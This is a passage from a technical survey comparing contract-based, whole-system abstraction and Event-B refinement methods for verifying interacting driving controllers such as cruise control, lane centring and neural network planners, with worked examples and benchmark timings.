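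To handle the 300-metre bend, the interface must include both the speed v and the bend's radius R. The invariant is then "lane centring is active → v² ≤ 3R". The cruise controller's proof obligation fails because its control law pulls the speed towards 33 metres per second whatever the radius. The engineer has to add an event that slows the car, and a variable for the road ahead so that it slows early enough.

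Once the shared invariants are proved, separate teams can refine the two machines, provided that each refined machine's joint invariant mentions only that machine's own variables, old and new. Suppose the steering team stores a maximum steering angle calculated from the shared speed, and its joint invariant requires this angle to match the current speed. The cruise controller breaks this invariant when it changes the speed, even though its own abstract machine allows the change.

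Banach and colleagues also advise engineers to group shared variables by purpose instead of by the machine that changes them. Their first model of an aircraft's landing gear grouped variables by machine and needed several invariants across interfaces, while a later version that grouped them by purpose needed none.

Banach's 2024 example has six machines: a ground controller, two drones that relay messages and three responders in a hazardous area. A seventh machine adds and removes hazards. The controller can launch the others in any order within a short time window, so the model does not need a separate state for every sequence. The drones must stay far enough apart that one accident cannot destroy both. The model leaves this to a route-calculating function that it does not define, so the separation depends on how that function is written.

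*Formally Verified Architecture Patterns of Hybrid Systems Using Proof and Refinement* extends an earlier pattern for centralised systems to several physical systems with several controllers, and verifies it in Event-B. An engineer who models a car as an instance of such a pattern can reuse its proof instead of starting again.

### Splitting a model after the proof

Event-B also lets engineers work in the opposite order to contract methods. They prove the interaction in one machine, then split the machine and refine the parts separately. *A Survey on Event-B Decomposition*, by Hoang, Iliasov and colleagues, gives guidelines for three styles of splitting. The Event-B wiki's *D23 Decomposition* describes two that Rodin supports, one in which the parts share variables and one in which they share events.

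Banach and colleagues use a high-voltage switch to illustrate refining a model before splitting it. An operator presses a button, and a lamp confirms that the switching has worked. They refine this single machine until it also contains a computer and a hydraulic system, each with its own copy of the button's state. One invariant is that the computer may signal the lamp only if it has registered the button press and the hydraulics are on. They then split the model into three machines, after which this invariant spans two interfaces.

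In Hybrid Event-B, splitting one machine into several can cause an interaction failure. Suppose a single machine has one event that starts an overtaking acceleration and another that starts a lane change, and each has a guard requiring that neither manoeuvre is under way. Whichever event occurs first disables the other, so the car never starts both. If the engineer puts the events in separate machines, both guards become true at the same moment, both events occur, and the car accelerates and changes lane at the same time. This problem does not arise in ordinary Event-B, where events never coincide.

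Banach and colleagues prevent it with a rule for mode events that need no outside input. If two such events are ever possible at the same time, at least one of the new machines must contain all or part of both. That machine can execute only one of them at a time, so the two events cannot happen together.

In *Problem Decomposition and Sub-Model Reconciliation of Control Systems in Event-B*, Yeganefard and Butler divide the problem even earlier. They separate the requirements into what the controller monitors, what it controls, its modes and the driver's commands, and model each part in steps before combining them.

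### An unverified controller in a verified system

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) gives the strongest example of an interaction inside one chain of refinements. Its system follows the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches between two controllers. The advanced controller aims for comfort and progress and may be a black box, such as a machine-learned planner. The baseline controller follows simple rules that engineers can verify.

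The rules come from responsibility-sensitive safety, which gives each traffic situation a condition that the car must maintain and a proper response that maintains it. A goal-aware version also ensures that the car can reach its destination. It splits a manoeuvre into subscenarios and works backwards from the goal to calculate the condition that must hold at the start of each. In the example, a car must prepare to merge, change lane twice and stop at a marked place on the hard shoulder.

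The condition for the final stop is D ≥ v²/(2b), where D is the distance to the target, v is the speed and b is the comfortable braking deceleration. The model has three machines.

The first machine has a single event, which moves the car by one control cycle. The car may reach any position and speed that its acceleration and braking allow, as long as it keeps the condition, stays within the speed limit and does not pass the target. The machine does not specify how a controller achieves this.

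The second machine adds the two controllers and the decision module. The advanced controller may do anything within the car's physical limits, the speed limit and the target position, and the model no longer assumes that this controller maintains the stopping condition. Guard strengthening therefore requires a proof that the condition still holds after whatever the controller does in one cycle. The proof uses a new invariant: while the advanced controller drives, the condition would still hold after one more cycle of full acceleration. To preserve that invariant, the decision module has to look two cycles ahead. Kobayashi and colleagues derived this switching rule from their attempts to complete the proof.

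Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and can brake comfortably at 3, with a cycle of 0.1 seconds. It needs 37.5 metres to stop. After two cycles of full acceleration, it would have travelled about 3 metres and would need 39.5 more to stop. The advanced controller may therefore continue only if the target is at least 42.6 metres away. At 42 metres, the decision module hands over at the end of the current cycle.

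The third machine specifies the baseline controller's response. The controller holds the speed for D/v − v/(2b) seconds and then brakes for v/b seconds. If the car enters this phase at 15 metres per second with 40.5 metres to go, it cruises for 0.2 seconds and brakes for 5, stopping after exactly 40.5 metres. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that this motion satisfies the requirements of the first two machines.

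The decision module may return control to the advanced controller when the two-cycle condition holds again. In this subscenario, it can do so only if the advanced controller slowed down in its last cycle. Otherwise, once the condition is false, it stays false, because the distance shrinks while the car cruises and braking leaves no extra distance.

The proof does not establish that the car reaches its target. An advanced controller that stops 20 metres short and stays there satisfies every invariant in the three machines. The stopping condition ensures only that the target remains within reach.

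A second case study covers the change into the final lane behind another car, the leader. Here the condition also includes a safe distance, v²/(2b) − u²/(2B), where u is the leader's speed and B its emergency braking. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with b = 3 and B = 8, the distance is about 23 metres. The formula allows for a leader that brakes hard, but the model's leader always keeps a constant speed. The proof relies on this constant speed for its claim that the gap cannot shrink while the baseline controller drives, provided the car is no faster than the leader.

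The model represents steering only as a timer that runs until the lane change is complete. It therefore covers how two controllers that take turns interact, and how the car interacts with the traffic ahead, but not how speed and steering interact in a bend. It also assumes exact sensor readings. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a margin for the difference between the real and the perceived target.

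Kobayashi and colleagues had to complete every proof obligation by hand, whereas *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) notes that Rodin usually proves most of them automatically. The model needs real numbers for positions and speeds, which requires an extension of the Event-B language, and Rodin's automatic provers work poorly on extended models. The difficulty therefore came more from Rodin's handling of real arithmetic than from the interaction. Kobayashi and colleagues expect links to external solvers to help. They also built a separate model for each subscenario, because the safety properties and the relevant cars differ, and reused only the three-step plan.

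### From requirements to formulas

*Modeling of a speed control system using Event-B* (2024) uses one model for a controller that takes account of the driver's chosen speed, a car ahead and a speed limit. The controller comes from the case study for the ABZ 2020 conference on formal methods. The modellers proved all the obligations for the invariants with Rodin's provers. They then ran the case study's scenarios in ProB, a tool that executes and checks such models, and found mistakes, ambiguities and omissions in early versions of the case study. The conference's 2025 case study, on highway driving, allows a neural network as the controller.

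A proof covers only the formula the engineer wrote, which may not match the requirement. Alotaibi, Hoang and Butler, in *A Rigorous Iterative Analysis Approach for Capturing the Safety Requirements*, combine Event-B with a hazard analysis of lane centring that includes the human driver. Their first machine allows the car to move only to positions inside its lane. Later refinements add a perception module, which requests help when its confidence is low, and a system that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

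The system must confirm that the driver is attentive before lane centring operates. The printed invariant reverses the implication: if the driver is attentive, the system is in one of its five operating stages. When the driver is distracted, the "if" part is false, so the invariant holds even while the car steers itself. The correct invariant would be that if the system is in one of those stages, the driver is attentive.

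Language models may make such errors easier to miss. *Event-B Agent* (2026) uses them to plan a series of refinements from requirements in ordinary language, propose the joint invariants and write the Event-B models. A model checker first searches for errors within a limited range, and theorem proving then guides further repairs. These checks can catch an incorrect refinement step, but they would miss a reversed implication that is true of the model.

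## Which approach costs less, and which one finds the interaction?

Contracts, whole-system abstraction and Event-B refinement can each expose both failures of the cruise-control and lane-centring pair (the mode conflict and the 300-metre bend), but only after an engineer has written down something about how the two controllers affect each other. The methods differ in how much of this interaction the engineer has to suspect in advance and how much work the proofs take.

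### The pair under each method

The steering controller can supply at most 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, so it needs the assumption v²/R ≤ 3, where v is the speed in metres per second and R is the radius of the bend in metres. Suppose the cruise controller guarantees v ≤ 33 and the road has no bend tighter than 300 metres. The compatibility check fails because v = 33 and R = 300 give 3.63. The check takes one line of arithmetic, which also shows that the two controllers would be compatible on roads with no bend tighter than 363 metres, or on the original road at speeds up to 30 metres per second.

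The compatibility check fails only if someone has written the speed assumption into the contract. Banach and Butler's lane-centring controller can always keep its guarantee by switching itself off, so an engineer can prove that guarantee without assuming anything about speed. The contract is then compatible with every cruise controller, including one set to 33 metres per second. If the contract instead requires the car to stay in its lane, and the steering model includes the limit of 3, the steering component's proof fails at that speed. The engineer has to add the speed condition to complete the proof, before anyone combines the components.

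Whole-system abstraction finds the mode conflict with the least effort. The engineer supplies the two mode diagrams and the requirement, and a search of the 20 combined states shows which event violates the requirement. Analyzing the bend takes more work because this model includes neither speed nor curvature.

Adding the speed and the radius to the model takes little computation. With 500 values for the speed and 100 for the radius, the product grows from 20 states to a million, which a checker can search in one second at a million states per second. The checker would find the car steering itself through the bend at 33. Proving a repaired design takes more detail, because the model then needs the distance to the bend, the steering angle and the car's position in the lane. With 100 values for each, the total reaches 10^12 states and the search takes more than 11 days. Rounding the motion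 to such a grid also adds movements that no real car makes, so some reported failures would be false.

Proving every obligation of the two published Event-B models would reveal neither failure, because no formula relates one controller to the other. If a joint model includes the coupling as an invariant, both failures appear as obligations that cannot be proved. A failed obligation identifies the event at fault, while a model checker also gives the sequence of driver actions that leads to the failure.

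None of the three methods identifies a quantity that the engineer left out. The simulator search by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues has an advantage here, because the simulator already contains the physics and the engineers state only requirements on the whole car. The search can show which quantities the components share, and a proof can then cover all their values.

### What engineers write and what they recheck

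| | Component contracts | Whole-system abstraction | Event-B refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | An assumption and a guarantee for each component, and the invariant for its proof | A simplified version of every component, and an argument that it allows everything the real one does | Every machine in the series, and the invariants that link each machine to the previous one |
| State space that remains | One component at a time | The product of the simplified components | None to search, but the number of obligations grows roughly as events times invariants |
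| Rechecked after a change to one component | Its own proof and its connections | Every model in which the change is visible | The machine where the change enters, and the later ones that build on it |
| Formalisms that fit together | Any, if the contracts translate into a common logic | One for each question, if the properties split cleanly | Event-B throughout, with outside solvers for arithmetic |
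| Failure that slips through | One caused by a quantity that no contract mentions | One that depends on an omitted detail, if no remaining variable can express the requirement | One between controllers that no joint invariant relates |

How much verification must be redone after a change depends on which part of the design changes. Suppose the car maker adjusts the constant C in the cruise control law, which sets how quickly the car approaches its set speed. With contracts, the engineer re-proves that the cruise component keeps its speed guarantee, and the steering proof still holds. The mode model does not contain C, so its results still hold. In Event-B, only the third cruise machine changes, and the engineer rechecks that C·Δ is at most A.

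If pressing the brake suspended cruise control instead of switching it off, a model checker would search the 20 states again in an instant. With contracts, the engineer would repeat the proof of the cruise component and the check of its mode connection to lane centring. In Event-B, the engineer would have to change the first machine, then review the whole refinement chain and every joint invariant that mentions the mode. Refinement therefore takes the least work when the early decisions are stable, and a car maker that buys its controllers from several suppliers cannot count on that.

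### Does dividing a system save time?

Any claim that decomposition saves work has to be tested against monolithic verification, in which a tool verifies the full composed model at once. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) compared monolithic verification with assume-guarantee reasoning on a set of finite-state systems. They tried every way of splitting each system into two subsystems, generated the necessary assumptions automatically, and used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then increased the number of repeated tasks in each system to see how each method scaled. They could verify larger systems with assume-guarantee reasoning than with monolithic checking in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. In their first report (2006), they had called the same result discouraging, although preliminary.

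The study measured the fully automatic form of the method, so its costs include the search for an assumption. An engineer who already knows that steering needs v²/R ≤ 3 skips that search. The systems also grew by adding copies of the same task, which is more like adding vehicles to a platoon than adding different controllers to a single car. The result is therefore more relevant to long platoons than to cruise control and lane centring.

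Whether decomposition outperforms monolithic checking can depend on which events the assumption refers to. In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou, Cobleigh and colleagues (2008) used a learning program to automate the search for assumptions. In one case study, the program outperformed monolithic checking by orders of magnitude when the assumption referred to only some of the events that the components share. Decomposition is more likely to help when a component depends on little of what its neighbour does, for example if steering needs only a limit on the speed.

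Müller and colleagues (2018) timed both kinds of proof for systems with continuous motion in *Tactical Contract Composition for Hybrid System Component Verification*. They ran all the proofs in KeYmaera X on the same laptop processor, and one user wrote all the proof scripts in a similar style. Times are in seconds. A manual step is one the user had to supply because the prover could not find it.

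| System | Two component proofs | Composition | Total | Monolithic proof | Manual steps, components / monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | 133 | 56 | 189 | 1,934 | 0 / 0 |
| Train control | 735 | 179 | 914 | 15,306 | 0 / 0 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 586 | 132 | 718 | 902 | 31 / 96 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 486 | 267 | 753 | 568 | 50 / 131 |

For train control, the monolithic proof took more than four hours and the component proofs took about a quarter of an hour. The paper gives a total of 873 seconds for the component proofs, but the parts add up to 914. In the one driving example, the proof with contracts took a third longer than the monolithic proof. Müller and colleagues explain that the cruise control model is small, that contracts add variables such as the time at which each motion starts, and that the monolithic proof used tricks for removing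 variables, and these tricks do not work with components.

The models in Müller, Mitsch and colleagues' (2017) *A Benchmark for Component-based Hybrid Systems Safety Verification* suggest another reason, which is that decomposition can save little when one component makes hardly any decisions. In the train model, the trackside controller chooses between two actions at each control step, and the train's controller has four possible paths. A monolithic proof has to consider eight combinations, or 16 if it covers both orders in which the controllers may run, while the two component proofs together consider only six. In the cruise control model, the car ahead has one path and the following car has three, so the combined model has six cases and the separate proofs have four. A team that knows the order in which its own car's controllers run also halves the number of monolithic cases.

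The composition step matters when a component changes. If the railway replaced the trackside controller with one that takes as long to verify, proving the new component and the composition would take 127 + 179 = 306 seconds, about a fiftieth of the monolithic time. If a car maker replaced the following car's cruise controller, the same calculation gives 351 + 267 = 618 seconds, more than the 568 for proving everything again. The reduction in manual steps is more relevant there, because 81 fewer steps probably matter more to an engineer than three extra minutes of computing.

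These counts leave out the work of writing the contracts, which are easy to get wrong. The follower relies on a guarantee about how far the leader moves between two readings. The 2017 benchmark guarantees that the leader advances at most its average speed multiplied by the elapsed time, so a leader that reports 20 metres per second could stand still for 0.1 seconds and end up 2 metres closer than the follower expects. The follower needs a lower bound, and the 2018 paper uses "at least". With the benchmark's wording, the follower's proof should fail, so the mistake would waste time but not make the result unsound.

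Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, measured how much decomposition shortens the search for invariants. Each clause of a global invariant must hold after every event of every component, whereas a local invariant must hold only after its own component's events and any outside behaviour the contract allows. In a joint model of the two driving controllers, for example, the engineer would have to show that every cruise control event preserves the lane tolerances, but a local proof about lane centring doesn't have to consider those events.

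The experiments used two database protocols, not vehicles. The first makes several databases agree on whether to commit a transaction. The tool Endive found a global invariant for this protocol in 34.82 seconds. When the protocol was split into three components, the searches took 30.43, 15.44 and 6.13 seconds. Splitting is therefore faster only if the searches run in parallel, because they take 52 seconds in sequence. Most of the difficulty is in the component that models the network, and splitting off the other two barely reduces it.

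Endive could not find a global invariant for the second protocol, which MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. Dardik and Kang wrote one by hand, and its machine-checked proof took 1,686 steps. The three local proofs took 61, 123 and 188 steps, or 372 in total. The global invariant has 17 clauses and the local ones have 18 together, so the local proofs were shorter because each clause took fewer steps to prove. Endive found one of the three local invariants. Dardik and Kang wrote the other two, the contracts and the division into components by hand, and did not report how long that took.

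### Three tools on the same lane-change software

*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) comes closest to a direct comparison on a vehicle. It examines a module from the Swedish company Zenuity that manages the stages of a lane change. A planner requests a change to the left, a change to the right or none, and the module sends commands to the part that plans the path. The car must move to the side it has indicated, but an earlier study had already found that it could indicate right, check for traffic on the right and then move left.

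Two of the tools search through states, as in whole-system abstraction. Selvaraj and colleagues translated the module's MATLAB code by hand into a model for Supremica, a tool for systems that change in discrete events. Together with the requirement, the model had 1,522,117 reachable states. Supremica searched it in less than a second and returned a 43-event sequence ending in the fault. They also translated the code into 250 lines of TLA+, a specification language, and the TLA+ checker found a five-step run to the fault. This run is shorter partly because one step can cover a whole function call, which the Supremica model splits into several events. Both models let the planner change its request at every call, so they over-approximate the planner and could report a fault that the real one never triggers.

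The third tool was SPARK, a programming language in which each procedure has a contract. Selvaraj and colleagues rewrote the module in SPARK and first gave it a single contract for the requirement, which was not enough for a proof. They then added contracts to individual procedures. SPARK proved most of these automatically, but warned that a few might fail, including the one that expressed the requirement. Such a warning can mean that the code is wrong or only that the contracts are too weak, and they could not tell which without further manual analysis. They concluded that it would have been better to break the requirement down into contracts before writing the code.

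The tools have different strengths. SPARK works on the code itself and checks for errors such as division by zero, which Selvaraj and colleagues found complicated to model in the other two tools. They did not aim to compare the tools' performance, and they tested one requirement with a known fault, so the study does not show which tool would find an unknown fault. It does show that a module with 20 variables can be small enough to search completely, in which case decomposition is not needed to avoid state explosion.

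None of these experiments used Event-B refinement. The closest evidence is the manual proof effort that Kobayashi and colleagues reported, but they did not build a monolithic model for comparison.

### The effort before the first proof

The times reported for these experiments don't include building the model. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) describes that work for a system that steers an aircraft along airport taxiways from the gate to the start of the runway. The system must follow the centre line, stop before marked lines and stay below limits on speed and acceleration. As in an autonomous car, one component chooses a route, another computes a trajectory and a third follows it.

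The engineers wrote two sets of contracts. One describes the order of events, for example that the route component reports completion only after the aircraft has arrived. The other describes the data, for example that each section of a route begins where the previous one ends. A different kind of solver checked each set. The solvers for the data had no built-in concept of a route or a trajectory, so the engineers had to define these. They even had to state that a position within one distance of a point is also within any larger distance of it.

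Pinto and colleagues judged the modelling effort "generally high" even for this simplified system, but did not report hours. They attribute this to the solvers' low-level languages and the lack of reusable libraries for concepts such as paths. The solvers also return answers in their own encoding, which makes it hard to see what to change in the design. Both problems would affect a car's contracts too. A shared library of definitions for lanes, bends and stopping distances would save more modelling effort on the second car than on the first.

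### Combining the methods

Engineers have tried to combine contracts and refinement since at least the 1990s. In *You assume, we guarantee* (1998), Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani used both on large verification problems and found that assume-guarantee reasoning succeeded only if they could construct suitable abstraction modules, which are simplified versions of the neighbouring components. Dardik and Kang's handwritten contracts from 2025 serve the same purpose.

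Contracts can also link components verified with different tools, as Cardoso, Luckcuck and colleagues do for robotic systems. The documentation of Sireum's HAMR, a tool for building embedded systems from components, describes one example, in which a program verifier checks each component against its contract. A separate system proof then takes all the contracts as axioms and runs the compatibility check once for every connection. For components that may run in parallel, it also shows that reasoning about one order of execution covers all the others.

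The system proof does not recheck the components, so it depends on the separate checks being correct. This suits cruise control and lane centring, where KeYmaera X could prove that the car slows to v² ≤ 3R before each bend and Uppaal could check the modes. The contract must then mean the same in both tools. If KeYmaera X proves the inequality at every instant, but the engineer enters it in Uppaal as a condition that holds only when the mode changes, the combined result is still sound but weaker than it could be. The result would be unsound if the engineer entered the inequality in Uppaal as holding at every instant when KeYmaera X had proved it only at each control step.

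Pinto and colleagues did not solve this problem in the aircraft study. They relied informally on the two sets of contracts using different variables, and called for a formal method to combine them. In the driving pair, the two views overlap because the cruise mode determines whether the controller holds the speed, and the speed determines whether the mode may change. An engineer who checked events and motion separately, assuming they were independent, could miss this interaction.

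In May 2026, Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026), in *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, joined contracts and refinement for a planner that works in discrete steps and a tracking controller that works continuously. Refinement here means that one layer's guarantee implies the other layer's assumption, not that one model replaces another as in Event-B. The contracts are:

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
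|---|---|---|
| Planner | Its predictions are off by at most a fixed amount | Each new target is close to the last one, and the system converges towards the goal |
| Tracking controller | Each new target is close to the last one, and disturbances are bounded | The system stays in the safe region at all times, and is close to the target at the end of each planning step |

The safety proof uses only the lower layer, which keeps the system in the safe region whatever the planner requests. Progress towards the goal depends on both layers and is proved by induction over planning steps. The planner sets a target using a measurement from the start of each step, and the tracking controller follows that target until the next step, so neither needs the other's output at the same instant.

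A common alternative is a filter that changes the controller's unsafe commands, such as an unsafe acceleration. The car then no longer approaches the target as the planner predicted, so the engineer cannot verify the two layers separately. Takayama and colleagues instead use a reference governor, which moves the target gradually and stops moving it when the system gets too close to the edge of the safe region. This leaves the tracking controller and its proof unchanged.

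The planner must wait for the tracking controller to settle before setting a new target. For example, under the cruise law from the Event-B model with C at 0.5 per second, an error of 1 metre per second takes ln(10)/0.5 ≈ 4.6 seconds to shrink to 0.1. A planner that relies on this accuracy could change the target speed only every 4.6 seconds, and a car at 33 metres per second travels about 150 metres in that time. Takayama and colleagues note that their condition is sufficient but can be stricter than necessary.

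The framework was tested in simulations of an energy store with a battery and a supercapacitor, not on a vehicle. Its safe region is a fixed shape with flat sides. The region can include the limit v ≤ 30, which would make the car take every road at the speed of its tightest bend, but not v² ≤ 3R, which has a curved boundary that changes with the road. Applying the framework to the driving pair would therefore require extending it or separately proving that the planner lowers the speed limit early enough.

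### If AI writes the proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. If AI can write proofs at that scale, saving human proof steps becomes a weaker reason to decompose a system. An AI system could take over work like the 96 manual steps for the robot and the 1,686 for the MongoDB protocol, and a car maker would then care less whether a proof took 1,686 steps or 372.

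Those proofs concern software libraries, where the proof is about the program code itself. A proof about a car also depends on equations for its motion, the grip of its tyres and the behaviour of other drivers, and no proof checker can test whether these match real driving. Autoware went outside the limits of Ishii's model, and even a perfect proof writer would not have prevented that.

The monolithic train proof also took more than four hours of machine time. It had no manual steps, so the delay came from the prover and its arithmetic solver. An AI system might find a proof that is quicker to check, since Müller and colleagues note that running time depends heavily on the proof script when a proof needs user input. But the system would still have to cover 16 combinations of control paths, compared with six in the component proofs.

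AI could also reduce the work of decomposition by proposing the contracts, as *Event-B Agent* does with joint invariants. A wrong proposal would waste computing time but not invalidate the result, as long as a checker verifies every step from the components to the requirement on the whole car. Engineers would then have to review that requirement, the model of the car and the assumptions about the road, but not the proposed contracts.

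Engineers still have to state the interaction with either use of AI. An AI system could prove that the published cruise controller holds its set speed, and the car would still leave its lane in the bend. If asked to prove that the car stays in its lane, the AI system would fail, and the engineers would have to work out, as with SPARK, whether the design is wrong or the proof writer has missed something. A model checker's counterexample shows directly that the design is wrong, which is a reason to search a small model of the whole system even when proofs take little effort.

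Monolithic proofs also require access to every component, and an AI system cannot prove anything about code that a supplier keeps secret. But a supplier could prove that its own controller satisfies an agreed contract, and a party that both it and the car maker trust could check the proof. The car maker would then need only the contract to check the controller's connection to the rest of the car.

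## What happens to the proof when a component is a neural network or an assumption fails on the road?

A contract, a simplified model and a refinement step each need a formula for what a component does. One line of arithmetic is enough for a cruise controller, but nobody has such a formula for a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) write in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for such networks. There are also too many possible inputs to list, since a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values.

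With contracts, an engineer can write the guarantee "reports every pedestrian within 50 metres", but cannot prove it without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. With whole-system abstraction, the engineer can over-approximate the network with a model that may output anything, but the checker will always find a run in which the network misses a pedestrian and the car hits them. In Event-B, the engineer cannot prove that the network does nothing the abstract machine forbids. Kobayashi and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their black-box controller do almost anything and adding a decision module that takes over in time.

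An end-to-end network has no internal variable for the speed limit or the gap to the car ahead, so an engineer has nowhere inside it to attach a contract. The only interface left is the one between the whole network and the actuators.

### Keeping a network inside a proved envelope

The ABZ 2025 conference set researchers a common case study, in which a neural network controls one car on a simulated highway and must not hit any other. In the single-lane version, the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The organisers supplied networks they had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward favoured high speed and penalised crashes.

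Prebet and colleagues began with a model of two cars in one lane, with no neural network. The other car may choose any acceleration within fixed limits at any moment, while the controlled car decides at least once every T seconds. When the controlled car is behind, an acceleration is safe if the car could keep it up for T seconds, then brake with the weakest braking it can count on, and still stop behind the other car, even if that car brakes as hard as it can. The control envelope is the set of safe choices in every state. In KeYmaera X, they proved that a car that stays inside the envelope never collides, however long the drive.

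Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second behind one at 20, both brake at 5 metres per second squared, and T is 1 second. If the car brakes immediately, it needs a gap of more than (900 − 400)/10 = 50 metres. It needs 80 metres to hold its speed for the next second, and 115 to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. At 70 metres, the envelope therefore permits only braking.

The network scores each of the three actions, and the car takes the one with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues proved by refinement that a car that picks actions this way and stays inside the envelope does nothing the first model forbids. A technique called ModelPlex then converted the envelope into a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. The formula contains no differential equations, so a computer in the car can evaluate it before each action.

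Engineers can use the formula in three ways. A monitor replaces an unsafe action with a fallback, in this case braking. A shield picks the highest-scoring safe action. The third way is to verify the network before the car drives. A tool called NCubeV searches all the states that satisfy the invariant for one in which the network picks an unsafe action. If it finds none, the network needs no monitor.

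The network had two layers of 256 neurons and had never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs in ordinary traffic. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions of inputs with unsafe actions. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, they produced 3,593 crashes. The table gives the results of separate tests, each with 1,000 runs that started inside the envelope. The figures for ordinary traffic come from the slides that Prebet and colleagues presented at the conference.

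| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary traffic, average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Car ahead brakes hard, crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Car ahead brakes hard, average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The simulator's cars follow a model that physicists designed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. Prebet and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network in traffic where the other cars often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to thousands of simulated crashes. In a few of these, the car had braked as the proof requires. Those crashes occurred because the simulator calculates motion in time steps, and they disappeared when the researchers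 shortened the steps.

The theorem applies to the written specification of the case, which differs from the simulator's default set-up. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the set-up for the supplied networks, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the target is 20, "brake" changes the target to 15 and the car speeds up. The network and the speed controller could each work as designed and still cause a crash, which would be an interaction failure. Prebet and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own networks with direct commands.

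They also had to assume that the software around the network correctly translates its scores into accelerations. Code verification can check this step. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and Gerasimou, 2025) presents a framework that checks the controller's code directly before the car drives.

The network in this case receives positions and speeds, not images. An engineer could not state the verification formula for an end-to-end network, because no formula relates the pixels to the gap. A monitor or shield could still work if a radar measured the gap independently.

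### Asking less of a perception network

A network that processes images only has to meet the requirements of the rest of the car. An engineer can derive these requirements, which contract theory calls the quotient. In the cruise control example of Vakili and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 metres per second behind one travelling at 20 needs a gap of about 35 metres, allowing for its reaction time. Suppose the controller brakes whenever the reported gap is below 40 metres. Perception then only has to avoid overestimating a gap of 35 metres or less by 5 metres or more, because underestimates just make the car brake early. Engineers can test this condition against a precise distance measurement without defining what a car looks like.

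Păsăreanu and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a car that must stop within 3 seconds if a traffic light is red. One contract requires the braking system and the vehicle to stop within 3 seconds once the network reports red. The other contract covers the network. To find conditions under which the network is reliable, a program groups similar training images that have the same label. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius, and a solver tries to prove that the network gives every input in the region the same label. The engineer can also accept a weaker result, such as that the network never reports a red light as green, even if it sometimes reports a green one as yellow.

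They tried the method on networks that output turning advice to help drones avoid collisions. The solver proved 177 input regions safe, ruling out every wrong label in 125 of them and only particular wrong labels in the other 52. Each network takes only five input numbers, far fewer than a camera image contains.

The network's contract covers only inputs inside the proved regions, so proving that the car stops at every red light would require showing that every image of a red light falls inside one of them, which nobody can do. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is conditional and propose guards that detect inputs outside the regions while the car is driving and trigger a fail-safe action. If the regions cover only a small share of real images, the car will take that action very often.

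### Contracts that hold with a probability

Engineers can also estimate how often a contract holds instead of proving that it always does. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines three kinds of evidence. For some components, the user supplies a proof, which the theorem prover Lean checks. For others, the tool simulates randomly chosen traffic scenes and counts how often the contract holds. The user can also assume a probability, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

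Each result has a probability, which is a lower limit on how often the contract holds in random runs, and a confidence, which is the chance that the testing procedure gives a correct limit. If a contract holds in all of 688 simulated runs, the tester can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that it holds at least 99 per cent of the time. Raising that limit to 99.99 per cent at the same confidence takes about 69,000 runs without a failure.

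If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This bound covers the worst case, in which the failures never coincide, so it is valid even if the two components tend to fail together, for example in heavy rain. The confidences multiply if the evidence for each contract is independent. Two contracts that each hold with 99 per cent probability at 99.9 per cent confidence give 98 per cent probability at 99.8 per cent confidence, and ten such contracts give 90 per cent probability at 99 per cent confidence.

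Testing two contracts on the same simulated runs breaks the independence assumption, but this does little harm because the combined confidence is still at least c₁ + c₂ − 1, which is also 99.8 per cent here. A more serious problem is that both probabilities must refer to the same distribution of runs, which a proof covering every run does not require. If the car maker installs a controller that follows other cars more closely, the sensors have to measure shorter gaps, and their old test result may no longer apply.

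Vin and colleagues demonstrate the tool on emergency braking. The car takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so in clear air. If two of the three readings are within a certain error of the true distance, the median is too, because it cannot lie outside their range. Both guarantees apply in 35 per cent of the scenes, so the tool counts these as successes without simulating them and uses all its simulations on the other 65 per cent.

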